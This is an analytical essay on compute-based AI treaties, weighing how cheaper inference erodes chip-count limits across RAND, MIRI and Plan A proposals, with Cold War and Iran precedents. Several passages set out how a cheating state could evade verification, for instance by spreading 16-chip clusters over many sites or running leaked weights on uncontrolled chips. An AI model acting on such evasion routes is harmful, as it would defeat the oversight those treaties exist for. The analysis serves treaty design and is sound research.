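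**Scores and real work.** A model that matches an older one on a benchmark may not match it at the job, as shown by the lower ratings users gave small models with good test scores. If the job takes three times as many chips as the benchmark implies, the limit lasts one more year at a 3x yearly decline, and this delay doesn't grow with time. Errors in long tasks could plausibly cause such a gap. If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 82% of its tasks, and one that manages 97% finishes 54%. The second agent would score only two points lower on a test of single steps, but it needs 1.5 times as many attempts per completed task. The state also has to notice which attempts failed.

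**Slower progress.** Slowing progress matters more because its effect builds up. In the table, a 10% annual slowdown means the logarithm of the annual factor shrinks by a tenth each year, giving gains of 3x, 2.7x, 2.4x, 2.2x and so on. That barely changes the time to 1,000 chips but nearly doubles the time to 16. With a 20% slowdown, the total saving never exceeds 243-fold, so the job always needs at least about 410 chips.

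The fall in costs seems likely to slow somewhat. Serving software can't use more than 100% of a chip's arithmetic capacity, and weights can't be rounded to less than one bit each. Roodman and Bye's data also show that the cost of an ability falls more slowly as the ability gets older, although profit margins explain part of this. But people who have predicted an end to progress in AI have a poor record, as Kokotajlo pointed out in his interview with Rodriguez and Cox. He was talking about what models can do, not how cheaply they run, though many of the same advances drive both.

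### Algorithms the hidden project can't get

The whole field achieved the 3x annual rate while thousands of researchers published their methods and several companies gave away strong models. A hidden project gets that rate only while others keep publishing. In the row where advances stop after two years, the project by then needs one-ninth as many chips, and it continues alone at 1.5x a year. It reaches 1,000 chips after 7.9 years instead of 4.2. The 1.5x is a guess, since nobody has measured how fast a small secret group improves inference without outside help. If publication stopped on the day of signing and the project managed only 1.5x a year, it would need 11.4 years.

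A project cut off in this way would also need chips for its experiments, leaving fewer for the job. It could hardly match a field with hundreds of times its computing power. The AI Futures Project relies on this when it argues that hidden projects fall behind. In its scenario, the covert project has 500,000 chips, while the rest of the world devotes roughly 100 million to AI research and development. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project concluded the covert project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. That estimate is for developing new AI, which is much harder than running today's models more cheaply.

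One of Plan A's four principles is that AI developers publish nearly everything about how they train their models, so that everyone can check for dangerous practices. A hidden project would learn about each improvement along with everyone else, which would supply some of the algorithms it lacks. To limit this, Plan A would hold back algorithmic progress and let most of the growth in AI come from more chips, which stay in inspected data centres. In the calculation, the hidden project would get the public rate of improvement, but that rate would be well below 3x.

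Critics doubt that governments can hold algorithms back. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers who can communicate freely will probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to make an AI superhuman on modest hardware, and he wanted legal restrictions on sharing AI research. Another thought such a discovery unlikely because about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of computing power, which small groups lack. Neither offered measurements. A third pointed out that if American and Chinese officials oversaw each other's laboratories, both governments would know about any breakthrough kept from the public and could run it on hidden chips. Secrecy would therefore keep the algorithm from criminals and small states, but not from the two governments best able to hide a fleet.

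The disagreement matters because the formula assumes smooth improvement, and a single large discovery would break that pattern. A tenfold jump would bring the date forward by 2.1 years at the 3x rate, whenever it came. Earlier advances do not suggest that such jumps are common for models that are already well tuned, but V4's software for AMD chips improved far more than tenfold within a month because it had started out so badly. A hidden fleet running a new model on unusual chips could see similar gains.

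### If the cost per task stops falling

If the annual factor is 1, the logarithm in the formula is zero and the job always needs 100,000 chips. A limit on deployment would then last as long as inspectors could keep the hidden fleet below that size.

Some short-term evidence points this way. Prices in Zhu's index stayed flat in the first half of 2026, and the interval for software repair includes a small rise in cost.

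Most measurements of the cost of completing a task show a fall. Erol and colleagues tracked the lowest cost of a correct answer for about a year to early 2025 and found that it roughly halved every few months on complex quantitative problems. Halving every four months would be an eightfold fall per year. That figure also reflects changes in margins and cheaper chips. The study covers only one year, in which the first reasoning models arrived, so it can't show what will happen over ten, though it makes a decade without any fall hard to believe. A treaty planner could reasonably use the no-fall case to see how much the limit's life depends on the trend. The limit lasts years if costs keep falling, and otherwise its life depends only on how well inspectors do their job.

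### Trading training for inference

The calculation so far assumes a fixed hidden model. But a developer can often get the same result from a model with less training by using more compute for each answer, or train a model more so that each answer needs less compute. Villalobos and Atkinson described this tradeoff for Epoch AI in 2023, before the first reasoning models went on sale.

It works in two main ways. A model can match a more heavily trained one, at a higher cost per task, by reasoning for longer or by making many attempts and picking the best. Or a developer can train a small model on far more text than the cheapest training run would need. The small model then performs like a larger one but uses less arithmetic per token.

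According to work that Ord cites, ten times more inference improves results roughly as much as three to ten times more training. A state whose hidden model had only a tenth of the training of the model it wants to match would therefore need at least ten times more inference. It would need about 125 times more if each tenfold increase in inference is worth only a threefold increase in training. The job that took 100,000 chips would then take between 1 million and 12.5 million. With progress of 3x a year, the state would need 2.1 to 4.4 years just to get back to 100,000. A much weaker model might never catch up, because the gains from extra inference often level off after a few tenfold increases. A treaty's limit on deployment is therefore stronger if the treaty also keeps the state from training or obtaining the better model.

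A state can shrink the fleet by using more computing power for training so that the job needs less for inference. Suppose training the state's current model took 1 million chip-days, and the job takes 100,000 chips for a year, or 36.5 million chip-days. Training a new model with three to ten times as much computing power would take 3 to 10 million chip-days, and the job would then need a tenth as much inference, or 3.65 million chip-days. A fleet of about 18,000 to 37,000 chips could supply the total of 6.7 to 13.7 million chip-days in a year, provided the job could wait until the training was finished. In later years, the job would need only 10,000 chips. The saving grows with the size of the job, because the state trains the model once but runs inference every day.

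Training a small model for longer than usual, so that it takes less compute to run, requires tens of thousands of chips with fast links between them. Verification schemes aim to detect this kind of training run, so inspectors who are good at finding such runs also protect the deployment limit. If a treaty allows training below some threshold, though, a cheating state could openly train a model this way within the allowance and then run it in secret.

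Falling inference costs also make the exchange more useful to a state that keeps all of its hidden chips. Suppose it has 100,000 chips and, after costs have fallen 3x a year for 4.2 years, needs only 1,000 of them for the original job. It could use all 100,000 for the same number of tasks, with 100 times more inference on each. If the exchange still held over that range, this would be worth as much as 9 to 100 times more training, giving the state a considerably more capable system without any new training.

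## How treaty proposals deal with cheaper inference

Drafters of AI agreements know that violations will need fewer and fewer chips, and they plan for this in different ways. A working paper by Baker and colleagues for RAND, an American think tank, leaves small deployments out of scope. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), sets a very low chip limit and adds a ban on research. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project's Plan A lets the number of inspected chips grow and holds back algorithmic progress instead. One critic of Plan A would rather dismantle the chip industry.

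| Proposal | Chips that trigger inspection | Answer to the falling chip requirement |
|---|---|---|
| RAND working paper | Thousands of high-end chips, used for months | Build defences before dangerous abilities spread |
| MIRI draft treaty | More than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster | Ban the research that makes AI cheaper |
| Plan A | Nearly all AI chips | Slow algorithms and outgrow the hidden fleet |
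| Dismantling the industry | Nearly all AI chips, with no new ones | Leave a hidden fleet without replacements |

### A threshold that moves with the frontier

Baker and colleagues avoided defining "large-scale" by any particular chip, because equipment that only data centres own today may be in ordinary homes some years later. A threshold set too high could miss models close to the frontier, and one set too low would mean inspecting consumer hardware. They think inspectors might reasonably start with a threshold as high as hundreds of thousands of chips, since frontier development was already near that scale in early 2025.

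A moving threshold suits rules on training, because frontier developers use more computing power each year. It works less well for a rule against running one particular dangerous model. About 850 GB300s can replace 10,000 H100s at running R1, so a deployment that was large-scale on the older chips would fall below "thousands of high-end chips" on the newer ones while running the same model and producing the same output. Better algorithms would reduce the number of chips further.

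Two of the paper's six kinds of verification might still catch a small deployment.

| Kind of verification | How it works | Could it catch a small deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips run only approved system software and log what they do | Possibly |
| Network taps | Devices intercept the data that chips exchange, for confidential analysis | Possibly |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices check that declared work adds up | Unlikely, because it can hide in the margin of error |
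| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Unlikely, because few people need to know |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Unlikely, for the same reason |
| National intelligence | Agencies spy on suspected violators | Unlikely, for the same reason |

The chip features could keep a model contained by encrypting every copy of its weights so that only chips with the same features could decrypt it. Inspectors could then, in principle, know every use of the model. But this works only for a model that has never left such chips. A state that already had an unencrypted copy could run it on hidden chips that lack the features. The two promising methods do little against such a state, even though it is the kind the deployment limit is meant for.

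Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden chips as a separate task for inspectors. They point out that a state trying to avoid detection will exploit the weakest part of the system. As violations require fewer chips, that part is increasingly likely to be the search for undeclared clusters. A state could also combine a small hidden cluster with a little undeclared work on declared chips. To allow for this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check at, for example, half the overall threshold.

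The technical methods are also unfinished, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round them until much more research is done. Citing a 2024 estimate, Scher and colleagues think it would take another two to five years to develop chip features that could withstand a state cheating in secret. If algorithms cut the chip requirement threefold a year, a given job would need 9 to 243 times fewer chips by the time the features were ready.

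In the RAND paper, Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to monitor the newest abilities, so that governments can understand them and prepare defences before they spread. They do not claim that it can keep a given ability out of reach indefinitely. If governments needed longer, they could restrict the manufacture and purchase of chips, and perhaps the experiments on algorithms that use the most computing power, though the paper calls this option costly. On this view, a deployment limit succeeds if it lasts until the defences work, so its value depends on the threat. Software companies can fix flaws in a few years, but protecting a population against a new pathogen may take much longer.

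### Sixteen chips and a ban on research

The MIRI draft has a far lower threshold. The US and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to sit in a declared and monitored facility. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over a network. Two ordinary eight-chip H100 servers, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would be at the limit, and a third in the same building would exceed it. Countries would have 120 days to move their clusters into declared facilities.

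The draft also limits training, measured by the total number of arithmetic operations:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |
| More than 10²² operations, up to the bans above | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only listed techniques |
| Fewer than 10²² operations | No approval needed |

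DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the highest limit.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips partly to fit these training limits. Running 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. A private owner could therefore do a small run, but a banned one would be impractically slow. Very few individuals own that many chips, so the rule would hardly affect hobbyists. Scher and colleagues also considered what inspectors can find. They note that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too, that 1,000 is unclear, and that anything below 100 may be quite difficult. The limit of 16 is therefore well below the size they are confident inspectors could detect.

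The draft has a procedure for lowering the limits. The head of the treaty's technical body can change the training thresholds, the cluster size and the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lasts 30 days, after which it needs the approval of the Executive Council. The council's first members are the US and China, and either can veto the change. The notes mention 8 H100-equivalents as a possible lower limit.

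Lowering the limit would not be enough on its own. If the number of chips needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, halving the limit makes up for less than eight months of progress. To keep pace, the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to about five after one year, and to about one after two and a half years.

Scher and colleagues use the same threefold rate to justify restricting research. Their figure is for training, but it is close to what Gundlach and colleagues estimated for running models. They argue that if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try. They also worry about sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed for a given ability by an estimated 7.2x, or nearly two years of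 progress at the usual rate. A completely different way of building AI might also need far fewer chips, and they concede that the treaty would fail if that approach succeeded.

Barnett (2025), who also co-wrote the draft, provides some evidence that limiting chips would not be enough on its own. He catalogued 36 innovations in pretraining (the main stage of training) used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computing power needed to develop each one. Among those that used significant resources, the computing power needed doubled every year. Even so, he concluded that a strict cap, such as eight H100s or the total computation used to train GPT-2, would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The catalogue includes only ideas that worked, and all of them concern training, so it doesn't show how much computing power it takes to develop better serving software.

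His finding also matters for hidden projects. A state with 1,000 hidden chips would have over a hundred times as many as his strictest hardware cap allows, so it may be able to make many improvements on its own after other countries stop publishing. The 1.5x a year assumed earlier for an isolated project could therefore be too low. But a secret project would have far fewer researchers than the field that produced these 36 ideas.

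### What the draft would let a cheating state run

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues mostly covers training. They say that if a model already existed that could cause a catastrophe just by being run, governments would also have to control inference, with more invasive measures than the draft proposes. They aim to prevent anyone from training such a model. They count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Many of these have public weights, and Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't keep people from using them, so they try only to prevent large modifications.

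Some useful modifications take too little compute to need approval. The 800,000-answer distillation project described earlier would take about 8 × 10²⁰ operations for each pass through the data, so even ten passes would stay below the approval threshold. By the same rough arithmetic, Z.ai's addition of sparse attention to an existing model took about 5 × 10²¹ operations, which also needs no approval, while DeepSeek's version took about 2 × 10²³ and would be illegal. A state could therefore do much of the work of making a hidden model cheaper to run without breaking the training rules. It could also break them without a large cluster, because 16 H100s would reach the 10²³ limit on further training in about ten weeks.

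The draft's restrictions on research may also miss some of the relevant work. Its definition of "methods used to create frontier models" excludes anything that doesn't change a trained model's parameters, and it gives prompting as an example. Better batching and speculative decoding don't change the parameters, so they may be excluded too. Officials might still be able to restrict such work under the draft's separate ban on research that endangers verification, since cheaper inference makes hidden fleets harder to find. But companies would have strong reasons to resist, because better serving software also makes permitted uses of AI cheaper.

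The definition of a cluster has a similar gap. Separate copies of a trained model don't need to communicate, so a state could put 16 chips in each of 60 buildings and run independent copies in every one. The draft forbids splitting up chips to evade the rules, but inspectors would be unlikely to find sites this small. With Erdil's set-up for Llama 3 70B, 14 chips run 272 copies, so the 60 sites could run about 16,000. Baker and colleagues address this by counting all the chips that one owner controls, wherever they are, but their threshold is in the thousands and this fleet has only 960.

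### More inspected chips, slower algorithms

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes Plan A, which would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The US and China would agree on a ceiling for AI capabilities and raise it together.

Most of the progress under the ceiling comes from extra chips, because a hidden project can copy algorithms that make models cheaper to run but gains nothing when an open laboratory buys more chips. The open projects therefore move ahead of the hidden ones.

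Plan A's supporters accept that the arrangement can't last forever. Astral Codex Ten gives three reasons to finish within a limited time: arms control agreements tend to collapse eventually, the hidden project might reach an intelligence explosion after more than a decade, and chips and algorithms will keep improving until somebody could train a dangerous AI on the sort of equipment a university owns. At that point no agreement could rely on inspection, because anyone might be hiding a few supercomputers. The essay says this would happen within "a few decades" but gives no calculation, and its author was giving his own opinion, not that of the project behind Plan A.

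Whether limits could last a few decades depends on how well regulators slow algorithmic progress. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes a million H100s today, and that a university could own a hundred. The number of chips required would have to fall 10,000-fold before the university could train one. At 3x a year, that would take 8.4 years. For it to take 20 years, the rate could be no more than about 1.6x a year. Better chips in university laboratories would shorten the time. This delay would not apply to a state that already had a dangerous model.

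Several readers doubted that regulators could manage such a slowdown. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a new training dataset. Academics notice that the company's model seems smarter, but the American regulator has only 200 staff and is also handling complaints about bias, persuasion and environmental harm. By the time officials act, companies elsewhere have copied the method. He thought governments could slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most. If so, progress of 3x a year would become about 1.7x, and a hundredfold fall in the chips needed would take 8.4 years instead of 4.2. The delay would make a real difference to a ten-year treaty, but not to one meant to last several decades.

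Plan A's rule that developers must publish their methods also drew criticism because it speeds the spread of any progress that still occurs. The project had hoped that companies would invest less in research if they had to share the results. According to a podcaster who interviewed one of the scenario's authors, that author has since agreed that most of the slowdown must come from regulation. Another commenter said that published techniques could make existing open-weight models dangerous. The podcaster replied to his other points but took no position on this one. That risk is probably the more serious problem for a deployment limit, since a hidden project could apply each new technique directly to the models it already has.

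A commenter who had worked on the project would reverse the plan, restricting the supply of chips and letting algorithms improve. He expects the chip shortage to slow algorithmic progress, and thinks this would buy 15 to 30 years in many cases. Barnett's results cast doubt on this, because many of the innovations he studied needed little computing power, but a worldwide shortage could still slow progress by reducing the number of experiments as well as their size. However, this approach would weaken a deployment limit, because the hidden fleet would still receive the new algorithms and the open fleet would no longer be outgrowing it.

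### Does a hidden fleet's size matter, or its share?

These proposals differ over what makes a hidden fleet of chips dangerous. Scher and colleagues consider tracking only new chips, which will soon far outnumber the old ones, but reject the idea because the risk comes from "the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just their proportion". In the discussion of Plan A, a defender of the plan argues the opposite, that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage while the rest of the world has so many more. Rodriguez and Cox summarise Kokotajlo's position similarly, saying that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with open projects.

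A formula separates the two measures:

> hidden fleet's share of the world's AI work = (hidden chips × work per hidden chip) / (all chips × average work per chip)

If the hidden project obtains every new algorithm, work per chip rises by the same factor on both sides, so the project's share of the total work depends only on how many chips each side has. But the amount of work it can do still grows with every improvement.

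The table applies this to the 500,000 hidden chips in Plan A, out of 200 million worldwide. It assumes that the hidden fleet gets no new chips and that the world's total doubles every year, an illustrative rate rather than the scenario's own forecast.

| Years after signing | Hidden fleet's share of all chips | Work it can do if algorithms improve 3x a year (start = 1) | Work it can do at 1.5x a year (start = 1) |
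|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.06% | 9 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 0.008% | 243 | 7.6 |

After five years, the hidden fleet's share is 32 times smaller, but the fleet can do up to 243 times as much work. Limits on the chips' memory and arithmetic would probably keep it below that maximum. Whether the treaty has become safer or more dangerous depends on whether the fleet's share or the amount of work it can do matters more.

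When a few copies of a model could help design a weapon, the amount of work an attacker can do with AI matters, even if other countries can do far more. Ord made this point about people who need only a handful of answers. A country with a million times more chips than an attacker is no safer from a new pathogen unless it has used them to develop vaccines, filters or detectors. Scher and colleagues doubt that it could always do so in time. They expect at least one AI-enabled technology to make attack cheap and defence infeasibly difficult, and give biological weapons as a possible example. This is their main disagreement with the RAND paper, which relies on defences being ready before the limit runs out.

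For a race to develop better AI, a project's share of the world's chips is probably the better measure. A project with one four-hundredth of them would find it hard to overtake everyone else, and harder each year. The effect of disinformation may also depend partly on share, because readers have limited attention and platforms can use AI to filter what they see.

Hacking falls somewhere in between. Defenders with more chips can search their own software for flaws and fix them first, but a fix protects nobody until users install it, as GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. The defenders there needed to deliver fixes faster, and more computing power would not have helped them much.

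Even where share is the right measure, a growing declared fleet protects the other countries only if they are allowed to use it. Under Plan A, they accept a limit on how capable their AI can be. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the best human experts and spend years making AI safer, while a hidden project would face no such limit. The declared projects would have far more copies during that pause, but the hidden project could eventually have a more capable model, and it isn't obvious that many copies of a weaker model would beat a few copies of a stronger one. The AI Futures Project relies on its estimate that the hidden project would need more than a decade to get that far, so its argument from relative share also holds only for a limited time.

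The commenter who would dismantle the chip industry argued that a state with a secretly built smarter AI could use it to plan how to seize a few percent of the declared chips, and then run the AI on those. Such a state would gain more as the number of declared chips grew. He would destroy much of the existing stock, the factories and the machines that make the most advanced chips. He thinks that rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years, that most of the hidden chips would fail after about five years, and that spies would be more than 70% likely to discover a covert project.

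Plan A's side replied that a hidden project would matter more in such a world, because everyone else would have almost no computing power. By 2040 it might have made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient and be a few years from automating AI research. That is about 1.3x to 1.6x a year, much slower than the 3x of the open field and close to the 1.5x assumed earlier for a project working alone. Plan A's side concluded that neither option was obviously better. If chips do fail within five years, though, dismantling has a clear advantage for a deployment limit, because it is the only one of the four approaches in which the hidden fleet wears out while the state has nowhere to buy replacements.

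### An efficient algorithm on modest hardware

All of this depends on dangerous AI continuing to need many chips. If the commenter is right to expect an algorithm for superhuman AI on modest hardware, sixteen chips might be more than enough, and the MIRI limit would be far too high. Plan A's growing fleet would not help much if a single copy could do catastrophic damage. If the danger still depended on the number of copies, the declared fleet would keep its lead only if the compliant states also used the algorithm, which could mean running the systems that the treaty was meant to delay.

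One commenter wanted governments to treat advanced AI research like military radar or nuclear weapons work, requiring security clearances for researchers and making it a serious crime for them to pass on what they knew. The AI Futures Project replied that Plan A already includes significant measures to slow algorithmic progress. It said stricter secrecy would have some benefits, but limits on what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI and developers' safety claims. It remained open to the stricter version if governments ever had the will for it.

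The commenter saw delay as the benefit of secrecy. When another participant pointed out that the American and Chinese governments would still have the algorithm, he agreed that this would be very bad news and put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95%.

Another participant first argued that scaling laws, the measured relationship between computing power and ability, would protect Plan A. An efficient algorithm might cut the cost of training, but a model's size would still limit what it could do. He withdrew the argument when he noticed that Plan A holds back algorithmic progress while adding chips. A breakthrough would then come with far more computing power available than there would otherwise have been, and with easy improvements still undiscovered.

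Scher and colleagues answer the objection with their research ban. Inspectors would check that approved training runs use only listed techniques, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of banned research. They would also monitor researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. If Barnett is right that small clusters are enough to invent many improvements, only monitoring researchers could work, because inspectors wouldn't see the chips. A government that wanted such improvements for itself could shield its researchers from questioning, much as it could hide its chips.

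The strength of the objection depends on how likely a very large jump is. Another gain as large as the transformer's, estimated at 7.2x, would shorten the time to a hundredfold reduction from 4.2 years to 2.4, which would be a serious problem for a short treaty but would not make it unworkable. Moving a training run from a million chips to 16 would take a gain of more than 60,000x. No single advance in current methods has come close to that, and Plan A's defenders say such leaps are rare. But the record covers a short period in which most researchers worked on variations of the same approach, so it is weak evidence about a different one.

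## Earlier agreements that capped equipment while it improved

Governments have capped equipment before while engineers were making it more productive. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers, although a single new missile could already strike several targets. In the 1990s the US required licences to export fast computers, and had to keep raising the speed above which a licence was needed. In 2015 Iran accepted a cap on the centrifuges it used to enrich uranium. The officials who wrote these rules knew the equipment was improving, and they dealt with this in different ways.

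### Missile launchers

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT I, ended in May 1972 with a treaty on missile defences (the ABM Treaty) and the *Interim Agreement* (1972) on offensive missiles. Under the Interim Agreement, neither side could start building new silos for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. Submarine launch tubes could increase up to a ceiling, but only if a country scrapped an older launcher for each new one. Each side checked the other mainly by satellite, which could count silos and submarines but not the warheads inside a missile. Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the numbers:

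| Launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based silos, frozen | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine tubes in 1972 | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine tubes allowed | 710 | 950 |

By then a single missile could carry several warheads and aim each at a different target, a design called MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles). According to *SALT Treaties*, the US tested it successfully during a year's delay before the talks opened in late 1969, five years ahead of the Soviet Union. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* notes that the number of American missiles had not changed since 1967, while the US was fitting more of them with MIRVs. The Interim Agreement did not stop this, and expressly allowed both sides to modernise their missiles as long as the silos grew by no more than 10% to 15%.

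The number of launchers therefore stayed almost flat while each one could deliver more warheads. The US deployed its Minuteman III missile with three warheads, so 1,000 silos could strike 3,000 targets. It tested its Poseidon submarine missile with up to 14. With 14 on each missile, the 656 submarine tubes the US had in 1972 would have carried 9,184 warheads. The largest Soviet missile with MIRVs, the RS-20, carried ten warheads.

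The American negotiators could hardly have overlooked MIRVs, since the US was deploying them. They dealt with the problem by limiting the agreement to five years, while the two sides negotiated something better. The State Department (1972) described the agreement to the President as "limited in scope and time", and the treaty history published by the Aerospace Corporation (2021) calls it "essentially a holding action". The American delegation warned that if the two sides had no fuller agreement within the five years, the US might have grounds to leave the ABM Treaty.

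The freeze met that modest standard, because it ended a Soviet build-up of silos that had continued during the talks. But when the two sides signed it, it was already out of date as a limit on how much either could destroy.

The two governments took seven years to agree on a better rule. At Vladivostok in 1974, they settled on an outline that allowed each side up to 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers, of which no more than 1,320 could have MIRVs. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), known as SALT II, added limits on warheads per missile.

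| What SALT II limited | Limit for each side |
|---|---|
| All launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 in 1981 |
| Missile launchers with MIRVs, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 |
| Missile launchers with MIRVs | 1,200 |
| Land-based launchers with MIRVs | 820 |
| Warheads on an existing type of land-based missile | The most it had carried in tests by May 1979 |
| Warheads on the one new type of land-based missile allowed | 10 |
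| Warheads on a submarine missile | 14 |

Because a satellite couldn't see inside a missile, the treaty relied on flight tests, which each country could watch. If a type of missile had ever flown with MIRVs, every launcher of that type counted as having them. The treaty also barred countries from rehearsing the manoeuvres for releasing an extra warhead.

SALT II came close to limiting output instead of equipment, but its limits were loose. They would in theory have allowed 16,800 warheads on submarine missiles, with 14 on each of 1,200 missiles. The US never ratified the treaty, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Both countries still kept to its terms until 1986, a year after it was due to expire, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

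### Exported computers

American export rules rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, lists the speeds above which an exporter needed a licence. The table's figures from 1996 to February 2000 apply to civilian buyers in a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia and India. Later figures apply to all buyers in those countries.

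| Date of change | Threshold in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

From 1996 to 2002 the threshold rose 27-fold, about 1.7x a year. By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times the speed that had defined a high-performance computer in 1992.

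Officials expected computers to improve and revised the rule to keep up, but they looked only about six months ahead. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. Manufacturers expected a machine with eight newer processors to reach 26,000 in early 2001, so the government set the limit just above that, at 28,000, which lasted less than five months. The 2002 threshold matched the speed of a popular server with 32 of Intel's Itanium chips.

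These revisions kept the rule enforceable but gave up most of the military protection. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat an account that engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. From 1996 even a military buyer in China could get a machine twice as fast without a licence. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, counted 172 military uses that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The President's report justifying that threshold discussed only 22 of them, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000).

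Experts disagreed about when controls had stopped being feasible. A 1995 Stanford study, which the government commissioned and relied on for the 1996 thresholds, concluded that MTOPS was a poor basis for controls because the technology had spread too widely. In 1998 GAO disputed part of this argument. Its testimony from that period, *Export Controls*, concluded that China, Russia and India could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sellers. American companies had reported no sales lost to foreign rivals in those countries.

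By December 2000 GAO considered the system "ineffective" for a different reason. Buyers could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster, and clusters of ordinary parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit. Officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory said that the skills to build clusters were available worldwide, though running a cluster was harder than building one. A hidden AI fleet split among many small buildings would exploit a similar gap without needing to link its computers.

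In 2001 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, both recommended dropping MTOPS. The think tank argued that no measure of computer performance would work. President Clinton also supported ending the controls in January 2001, but a 1997 law required him to keep them. In December 2005 the countries that coordinate such controls adopted a new measure of speed, so the thresholds remained, but in different units.

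### Iran's centrifuges

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors typically need 3% to 5%, and weapons about 90%. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium gas, so that the slightly lighter uranium-235 collects nearer the centre. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units:

> separative work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

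P, W and F are the kilograms of enriched product, waste and original feed, and p, w and f are their shares of uranium-235. Making 25 kilograms of 90% uranium, roughly enough for one bomb, from natural uranium takes about 4,800 units if the waste still contains 0.3%. The time it takes is

> years to a weapon's worth = separative work needed / (centrifuges × work per centrifuge per year)

Analysts call this the breakout time. If Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, does about one unit a year, 5,060 of them need about 11 months. The same number of centrifuges, each four times as productive, would need less than three months. Actual estimates also depend on a country's stock of partly enriched uranium, since most of the work goes into the early stages of enrichment.

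The negotiators therefore limited several things at once. The details are in *Annex I*, the technical part of the deal, which the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) published.

| Limit | Duration |
|---|---|
| 5,060 IR-1 machines enriching uranium | 10 years |
| Restricted testing of better centrifuges | 10 years, with some easing after eight and a half |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67% | 15 years |
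| A stock of no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium gas | 15 years |
| Monitoring of the main centrifuge parts | 20 years |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years |

The stock limit applied to output. The 300 kilograms of gas it allowed held about 7 kilograms of uranium-235, a third of what a bomb would need. The research limits applied to particular machines. For example, Iran could test the IR-4 in groups of no more than ten, and it had to wait eight and a half years before testing the more advanced IR-6 and IR-8 in groups of up to 30. It also could not use other enrichment methods, such as lasers, for ten years.

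According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Longevity of Major Iran Nuclear Agreement Provisions* (2015), the ten-year limits on enrichment were meant to keep the breakout time at one year or more. The negotiators expected it to shorten afterwards. The agreement's main text, reproduced in the Iran Primer's *The Final Deal*, provides for a "gradual evolution" of Iran's enrichment after the first eight years. After seeing a confidential Iranian plan for years 9 to 13, the Institute for Science and International Security (2016), an American research group, lowered its estimate of the breakout time in year 13 from six months to four.

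The deal did not last long enough to test that schedule. Chin and Lincy (2017) found in *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* that after two years Iran was largely keeping to the nuclear limits, though it pressed against them and sometimes exceeded them. The US withdrew in May 2018, and from mid-2019 Iran exceeded the limits one after another. The ten-year cap on centrifuges held for about four years and ended for political reasons, before better centrifuges could make it ineffective.

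### How long a treaty is meant to last

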